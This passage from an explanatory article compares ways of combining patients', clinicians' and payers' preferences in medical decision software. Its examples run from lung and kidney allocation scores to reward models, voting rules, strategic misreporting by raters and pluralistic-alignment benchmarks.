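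The new weights took effect about six months after the emergency vote, and public comment opened around the same time. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which is a patient group, and an international society of heart and lung specialists campaigned against the weights. Two directors of a Florida lung programme argued that hospitals unwilling to travel could already filter out distant offers, so the score did not need to discourage other hospitals from travelling.

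Sinha also wanted the change reversed, but said that if the board kept it, the five points should come from children's priority alone. He argued that a child with 15 points would still outrank any adult, however sick. Because the weights are public, anyone can check such a claim with a calculator, and the formula doesn't support this one. An adult with ten expected days of life gets more than 20 points for urgency, which could outweigh a stable teenager's 15.

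The emergency measure expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent. The board's August 2026 agenda did not include a vote on it.

### Kidneys and federal oversight

OPTN had planned to move every organ to a score of this kind. In July 2025, HRSA paused all new work on the plan, including the kidney score, until OPTN dealt with the problem of candidates being skipped. One member of the kidney committee objected that both jobs could proceed together (OPTN, 2025). The problem was still unresolved in August 2026, when the board was preparing a policy on out-of-sequence offers for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026). The weights that 431 people helped to suggest in 2022 have not yet been used to rank candidates.

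The government has meanwhile changed who supervises the system. The non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing was the sole contractor running the network for more than 35 years. It still ran the matching system in January 2026, according to *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026). But HRSA has separated the board from the contractor, held a special election for the board's 34 members and launched a public dashboard of skipped patients, according to *HHS reforms organ procurement* in Becker's Hospital Review. In June 2026, HRSA chose another company to oversee safety and compliance.

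At that month's board meeting, a member asked when the dashboard would show results by organ, so that people could judge the lung change. HRSA was still working on that breakdown, according to OPTN (2026). The public could therefore see the new weights but not yet their effect on skipping.

### Weights estimated from survey choices

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between patients, whereas OPTN asked about goals in the abstract. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

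The researchers first asked people which attributes an allocation should take into account. They then showed 289 online participants pairs of invented patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). Those attributes make eight possible profiles. The team fitted the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

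probability of choosing patient i over patient j = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

and w is the weight for each patient's profile.

| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past skin cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Past skin cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past skin cancer | 0.024 |
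| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Past skin cancer | 0.003 |

Under this model, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks would be chosen over an otherwise identical 70-year-old 93% of the time (1/1.070). A 30-year-old who drinks heavily would be chosen over a 70-year-old who rarely drinks only 60% of the time (0.103/0.173).

Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties, so no preference could reduce the number of transplants. In simulations, patients with favoured profiles got kidneys more often than under an algorithm that ignored the profiles, and those with disfavoured profiles less often. The results depended mostly on how the weights ranked the profiles, not on their exact values. Small errors in the weights therefore have little effect, but a narrow majority preference becomes a fixed rule. The young heavy drinker wins every tie against the old light drinker,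 although four people in ten would have chosen the old light drinker.

People also change their answers about who should get a kidney. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found a case difficult. Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about such choices and found that some changed their minds or lacked confidence in their decisions.

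Random changes in people's answers may do little damage to a ranking. If 60% of people truly prefer one patient and everyone gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, a survey would still find 57% in favour (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks. The lung score is more vulnerable because it depends on the size of each weight as well as the order. Candidates A and B changed places when one weight rose by five points, even though that weight was still smaller than those for urgency and survival. Something that pushes most people's answers the same way, such as a news story about a dying child, could change both the order and the sizes.

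The survey participants could also penalize drinking, which is not an attribute in the lung score. A federal regulation called the Final Rule requires organ allocation to rest on sound medical judgment and limits the use of a candidate's place of residence. The law can therefore rule out a popular preference before anyone assigns it a weight. But an attribute without its own weight can still affect the score through a prediction. Old age has no weight in the lung score, yet the Florida directors point out that older patients with scarred lungs lose points because the model predicts shorter survival after a transplant.

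## Combining the parties' feedback in one learned objective

The lung score's weights are public, so a patient's doctors can work out how much each factor lowered her score. A reward model also turns many people's aims into one number, but nobody writes down how much weight each aim gets. That depends on who rated the answers and how the developer fitted the model to their choices.

Take a patient for whom surgery, a drug and waiting are all medically reasonable. The utilities below are invented.

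| Party | Surgery | Drug | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Clinician | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Payer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

### From choices to a reward

Raters usually pick one of two answers instead of stating utilities. Developers fit a reward model to the picks with the Bradley–Terry formula that Freedman's team used for kidney patients, with each weight written as e^r:

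probability of choosing a over b = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b))

where r is an option's reward. Options with equal rewards each win half the time, and an option whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

The formula assumes that all raters share the same rewards and disagree only by chance, but the patient and the payer in the example disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a flexible model with unlimited data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of choices it wins, averaged over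 its rivals.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that options with more wins get higher rewards. An option's predicted wins rise with its reward, and at the best fit they must equal its actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering the reward would improve the fit.

Suppose a third of the raters represent each party and always pick the option their party prefers.

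| Option | Wins against surgery | Wins against drug | Wins against waiting | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | – | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.47 |
| Drug | 33% | – | 67% | 50% | 0 |
| Waiting | 33% | 33% | – | 33% | −0.47 |

Surgery scores highest. If the payer's share of the raters is q, surgery scores 1 − q, waiting scores q and the drug always scores one half. The developer can therefore change the advice from surgery to waiting by hiring more than half of its raters from the payer. With 60% payer raters, for example, surgery scores 40%, the drug 50% and waiting 60%.

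The drug never wins outright, although no party ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. It can't do that here because the two camps rank the options in exactly opposite orders.

Some medical systems have only one kind of rater. *MedArena* (2026) used a Bradley–Terry model to rank 12 language models from 1,571 preferences, all from clinicians. The clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than factual accuracy as reasons for their choices. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes updating a reward model whenever clinicians override its recommendations. A patient's wishes would then affect the reward model only if a clinician acted on them.

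Many developers also keep only the raters' majority choice for each pair before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the example, that would record surgery as the winner of both its comparisons and delete the payer's dissent.

### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two options doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. Suppose the patient is nearly indifferent, with utilities of 0.62 for surgery, 0.61 for the drug and 0.60 for waiting. All the choices stay the same, so the fitted rewards do too. But the three parties' utilities now add up to 1.52 for surgery, 1.71 for the drug and 2.00 for waiting.

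Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method relying only on pooled choices can always find the option with the highest average utility, however much data it has. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to leave out information that matters a great deal to poorer students. A medical chatbot could stop mentioning hospitals' charity care for the same reason.

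Giving less influence to strong preferences is sometimes wise, because a few people with extreme views could otherwise control the result. Pooling also works well when the raters' disagreement is random and affects every option alike, because the fitted rewards then usually rank the options as average utility would.

Developers can get more information by asking each person for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a group that doesn't care from one split evenly between two camps with strong, opposing preferences. Asking each person for a second comparison makes this possible under some assumptions about how preferences vary. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

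The list of answers also affects the result. If the developer adds "wait and review in three months" to the original example, the drug's Borda score rises from 50% to 56% because it now beats two versions of waiting, although nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen by accident, since a language model can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can give near-copies less weight, but they then have to decide which answers count as copies, and two treatment plans that read almost identically may cost the patient very different amounts.

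A real reward model also uses the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank one answer above a second even when every rater preferred the second.

### Four rules and three recommendations

Even if a developer could measure everyone's utilities, the recommendation would depend on how it combined them.

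| Rule | Surgery | Drug | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest equal sum | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Surgery |
| Best result for the worst-off party | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Drug |
| Highest sum with 60% weight for the payer and 20% for each other party | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.74 | Waiting |
| Highest utility for the patient, if the payer gets at least 0.4 | Not allowed | 0.6 | 0.3 | Drug |

The equal sum assumes that a gain of 0.1 for one party makes up for a loss of 0.1 to another. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between risky options, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights or establish that 0.1 on one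 party's scale equals 0.1 on another's.

The patient's scale could come from a standard gamble between full health and death, but an insurance company can't take that gamble. Analysts might instead stretch each party's scale so that its worst option scores 0 and its best 1. The sums would then be 2.0 for surgery, 1.58 for the drug and 1.0 for waiting. Choosing the units is partly a choice of weights. On the original scales, waiting wins once the payer has about 36% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, but on the stretched scales the payer needs more than half.

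A developer could avoid comparing utilities by using only rankings, but Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this limits what a rule can do. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without regard to the others, and doesn't let one person decide everything. Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why a second version of waiting could raise the drug's score. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that correspond to other voting rules, so that developers can choose which conditions to keep.

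Protecting the worst-off party also requires comparing the parties, since someone has to judge that a score of 0.1 for the payer is worse than 0.3 for the patient. This rule treats an insurer's financial loss like a person's suffering, which is hard to defend. It makes more sense when applied only to groups of patients.

Giving the payer 60% might be reasonable if the payer represents thousands of other members whose care depends on the same money, but it would be hard to justify if the savings went to shareholders. The minimum for the payer avoids trading one party's utility against another's, but the result depends heavily on its exact level. If it were 0.41 instead of 0.40, only waiting would qualify.

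### How a party could game each rule

All these rules can reward a party for misreporting what it wants.

| Rule | False report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices, with 40% payer raters | Payer's raters pick the drug over waiting | Drug instead of surgery |
| Equal sum | Payer rates the drug 1.0 | Drug instead of surgery |
| Worst-off party | Payer rates the drug 0.2 | Waiting instead of the drug |
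| 60% weight for the payer | Patient and clinician both rate the drug 1.0 and waiting 0 | Drug instead of waiting |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the payer | Payer rates the drug 0.3 | Waiting instead of the drug |

In the pooled-choices example, honest answers give surgery 60%, the drug 50% and waiting 40%. When the payer's raters pretend to prefer the drug to waiting, the drug's score rises to 70%. The patient's and clinician's raters could respond by falsely ranking the drug below waiting. But if the payer's raters then answered honestly, waiting would win with 70%, which is the worst result for the patient and the clinician.

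Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, do almost unlimited damage to one existing method. They also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off raters. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total utility with k raters, or a quarter with one rater each for patients, clinicians, payers and regulators. This limit follows from an older voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one fixed rater decide or choose between two fixed options.

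One proposal is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and use the median, which is approximately strategyproof under some conditions. A simplified version takes the median utility for each option, which gives 0.8 for surgery, 0.6 for the drug and 0.4 for waiting. If the payer now rates the drug 1.0, the drug's median rises only to 0.7 and surgery still wins. However, the median also does not reflect strong feelings that are honest, so a small group of patients who would suffer badly from surgery could not move it either.

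*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about ordinary training. When raters can change the direction of their choices but not the intensity, the method approaches a strategyproof rule that votes on each issue separately. This probably helps little with the three treatments, because the vote between the drug and waiting can decide whether the drug moves ahead of surgery.

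Paid raters on short contracts have little reason to manipulate their ratings, but staff at an insurer or drug company might. An opioid maker paid Practice Fusion to shape an alert, and influence over ratings could be harder to detect. Developers could use a simulation to look for weaknesses before release. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) does this for hospital rules, using simulated providers who adapt their behaviour to payments and audits.

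### Weighted sums and protection for the worst off

Developers often use weighted sums because they are simple. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical model trained on several rewards, including ones for expert knowledge, user feedback and format. The developers put the rewards on a common scale, then adjust their weights according to task difficulty, safety and how much the rewards overlap. This is meant to stop the model from gaining points for style at the expense of accuracy. But weights that keep changing would be harder to publish than the lung score's fixed ones.

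A weighted sum can also miss a compromise. In the example, it can rank the drug first only if the patient has less than a sixth of the weight. If the patient and the clinician have equal weights, raising the payer's weight moves the recommendation straight from surgery to waiting.

Training for the worst-off group can lead a model to favour the drug, but the developer first has to know which raters belong to which group. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method doesn't need that information. It estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. In the example, the drug's range is 0.4 to 0.7 and surgery's is 0.1 to 0.9, so a developer who wanted to avoid very bad results for anyone could favour the drug. The method detected disagreement in a real dataset that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, but it doesn't show whether the low end of a range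 reflects a patient in pain or an insurer losing money.

### Legal limits and safety

The outcome of some conflicts should not depend on the weights. If a patient has a legal right to active treatment, the software should remove waiting from the options before comparing them. It would then recommend the drug, by 0.50 to 0.40, even with 60% of the weight on the payer.

It is risky to rely on training to keep objectives such as safety above a required threshold. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) says that a training method called MODPO ensures they never fall below it, but an experiment with MODPO in mental health supported only a weaker claim.

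*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them. The researchers trained models in several ways and compared their answers in pairs. The table shows each model's average win rate against its opponents.

| Training | Wins on empathy | Wins on safety |
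|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety, with MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Empathy and safety, with their losses added together | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separately trained models merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |

MODPO traded some empathy for a clear gain in safety, and it kept more empathy than the other combined methods. But when the researchers trained for five therapeutic criteria plus safety, with no guaranteed minimum for safety, the model's safety advantage over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant.

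A language model made these comparisons by simulating 50 patients, using profiles from the survey. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each answer later preferred the model trained on all the criteria to the untrained one, as did people recruited online. On safety, the simulated patients agreed with the majority of clinicians 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an individual clinician. The survey therefore gave patients some influence over the objective, but a language model inferred how their preferences applied to each answer.

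### A stated budget

A payer's interest in cost could be expressed as a published spending limit instead of a hidden part of the reward. Suppose ten patients like the one in the example share a budget of $120,000. Surgery costs $20,000, the drug costs $10,000 and waiting costs nothing. The software maximises the patients' total utility within the budget, without using the payer's utilities.

Anyone could check the prices and the total, and the payer could not get a different result by exaggerating its dislike of surgery. A patient who lost out would also know that money was the reason.

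But the budget doesn't determine who gets what. Two operations and eight courses of the drug cost $120,000 and give a total utility of 6.6. Six operations cost the same and also give 6.6, but leave four patients waiting. The hospital would need another rule, such as protecting the worst-off patient, to choose between these two plans. Patients would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they wanted surgery.

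### Separate models for each party

The developer could also train a separate reward model for each party. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use these models. The system can show several answers, pick the model that best matches a user's stated preference, or choose a model at random each time.

Choosing at random preserves variety across many users, which is useful for creative writing. In the example, it would recommend surgery to two-thirds of patients and waiting to the rest, for reasons unrelated to their health. It would never recommend the drug, because it is nobody's first choice.

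Showing all three parties' scores for all three options would be more useful. A clinician could see that the payer objects mainly to surgery and that the drug is a possible compromise. The hospital would still need a rule for cases where nobody had time to negotiate. Separate models also need enough raters from each party. People who never give feedback would be missing from all the models, as they are from insurers' appeals data.

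### Utilities from the patient

A system can leave the patient's values out of training and ask for them when they matter. A single risk model predicts the outcomes of each treatment, and each patient rates those outcomes, so two patients with the same prediction can get different recommendations. Suppose the model predicts that surgery cures everyone but leaves half with a lasting side effect. A patient who gives life with the side effect a utility of 0.8 values surgery at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Another patient, who gives it 0.1, values surgery at 0.55 and would do better with a drug valued at 0.6.

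Kathleen Creel and colleagues made a similar proposal for scans in a 2022 commentary, which Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) summarises. Patients would fill in a short questionnaire on, for example, whether they would rather risk complications from treating a harmless tumour than miss a cancer. The threshold might be 90% for someone wary of treatment and lower for someone afraid of a missed cancer.

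Software could apply that personal threshold by itself, but Creel and colleagues would rather have it show the doctor the probability of disease and let the doctor combine that with the patient's wishes. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also rejected leaving the doctor out. A doctor can use clinical judgment and make allowance for a badly completed questionnaire. But the doctor's own values, which may differ from the patient's, can then again influence the decision. The software could show the patient's threshold beside the probability, so that the doctor would at least know when a recommendation departed from it.

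Software can follow a stated attitude to risk in simple tests. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and an older kind of AI system on choosing insurance plans for three people with low, medium and high risk tolerance. All three systems did about equally well, though the older one was slightly better for the person with medium tolerance. Because the people were invented and a neural network estimated the risk tolerance behind each choice, the test doesn't show that real buyers would have accepted the plans.

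Patients often state their values in ordinary language instead of numbers. In Basu's small pilot, statements about risk tolerance moved the models' recommendations most (an average index of 0.31), and statements about autonomy moved them least (0.09). The autonomy figure may be low partly because the pilot scored how aggressive the treatment was, which is a poor measure of respect for autonomy. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models may steer patients who are still working out what they value. A chatbot that collected a patient's utilities could influence those utilities by how it described side effects.

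### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients can't answer questions because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Relatives usually speak for them, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that such representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68% of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people with similar characteristics want. Brian Earp and colleagues have since proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's writing and past medical decisions.

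A predictor could improve on 68% without being perfect, and it could spare relatives some of the burden of deciding. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that a prediction from group statistics doesn't respect a patient's autonomy, even when it is right. A man may refuse a ventilator for his own reasons, not because most men his age would. Earp's version partly addresses this objection by using evidence about the individual. But it requires a lot of private material, and people's views can change after they fall ill.

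Past medical decisions also reflect prices, so a predictor could wrongly infer a preference for less treatment from the choice of a cheap drug. A payer that ran the predictor would have a financial reason not to correct the error. A prediction would be more useful to the daughter of the man on the ventilator if she could compare the evidence behind it with what she remembered.

### Experiments with many viewpoints

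Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for methods that preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. A model might present the range of views on a question, answer from a view the user requests, or express each view in proportion to how common it is in a population.

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built *VITAL*, a health benchmark for all three tasks, with 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. They took the material from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas, and used a language model to select the parts about health. People checked a tenth of the selected material and judged about 80% of it to be health-related. One question concerns a parent whose overweight 12-year-old refuses to lose weight.

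Another model measures coverage by checking whether an answer's sentences express each value listed for a situation. The table combines results from Shetty and colleagues with those of two later methods. "Simple instruction" means asking the model to reflect diverse views.

| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
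| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces EthosAgents, a method in which a language model creates six characters for each situation, such as a "Public Health Steward", and writes comments as each of them. The main model then summarises the comments. The method did very well with the two Qwen models, but it covered fewer values than the simple instruction with four of the seven models. Zhong and colleagues did not include that instruction in their comparison. Elsewhere they report 25.5% for what appears to be the same test of Qwen2.5 14B, which would put the method below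 the plain model on that test.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects six relevant values from a fixed list of 31 and changes the model's internal activity to produce a comment reflecting each one. It beat the simple instruction in all seven models, but by only about two or three percentage points in five of them. The models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

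Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tend to get higher coverage scores, as also happens with HealthBench's rubrics. But a patient choosing between surgery and a drug may not want a longer list of ethical positions.

The characters in EthosAgents and the values in VISPA stand in for viewpoints that no patients, clinicians or payers supplied. For their human evaluation, Zhong and colleagues had two of the paper's co-authors judge which answers better reflected diverse values. A model could generate plausible insurer and patient viewpoints that still differ from what real insurers and patients would accept.

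Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should state whose preferences define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both an aim and a real human group to measure it against. They also show how an accurate average can hide large errors. Suppose 80% of patients and 20% of payers' staff favour surgery in a given case, and a model predicts 20% for patients and 80% for staff. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.
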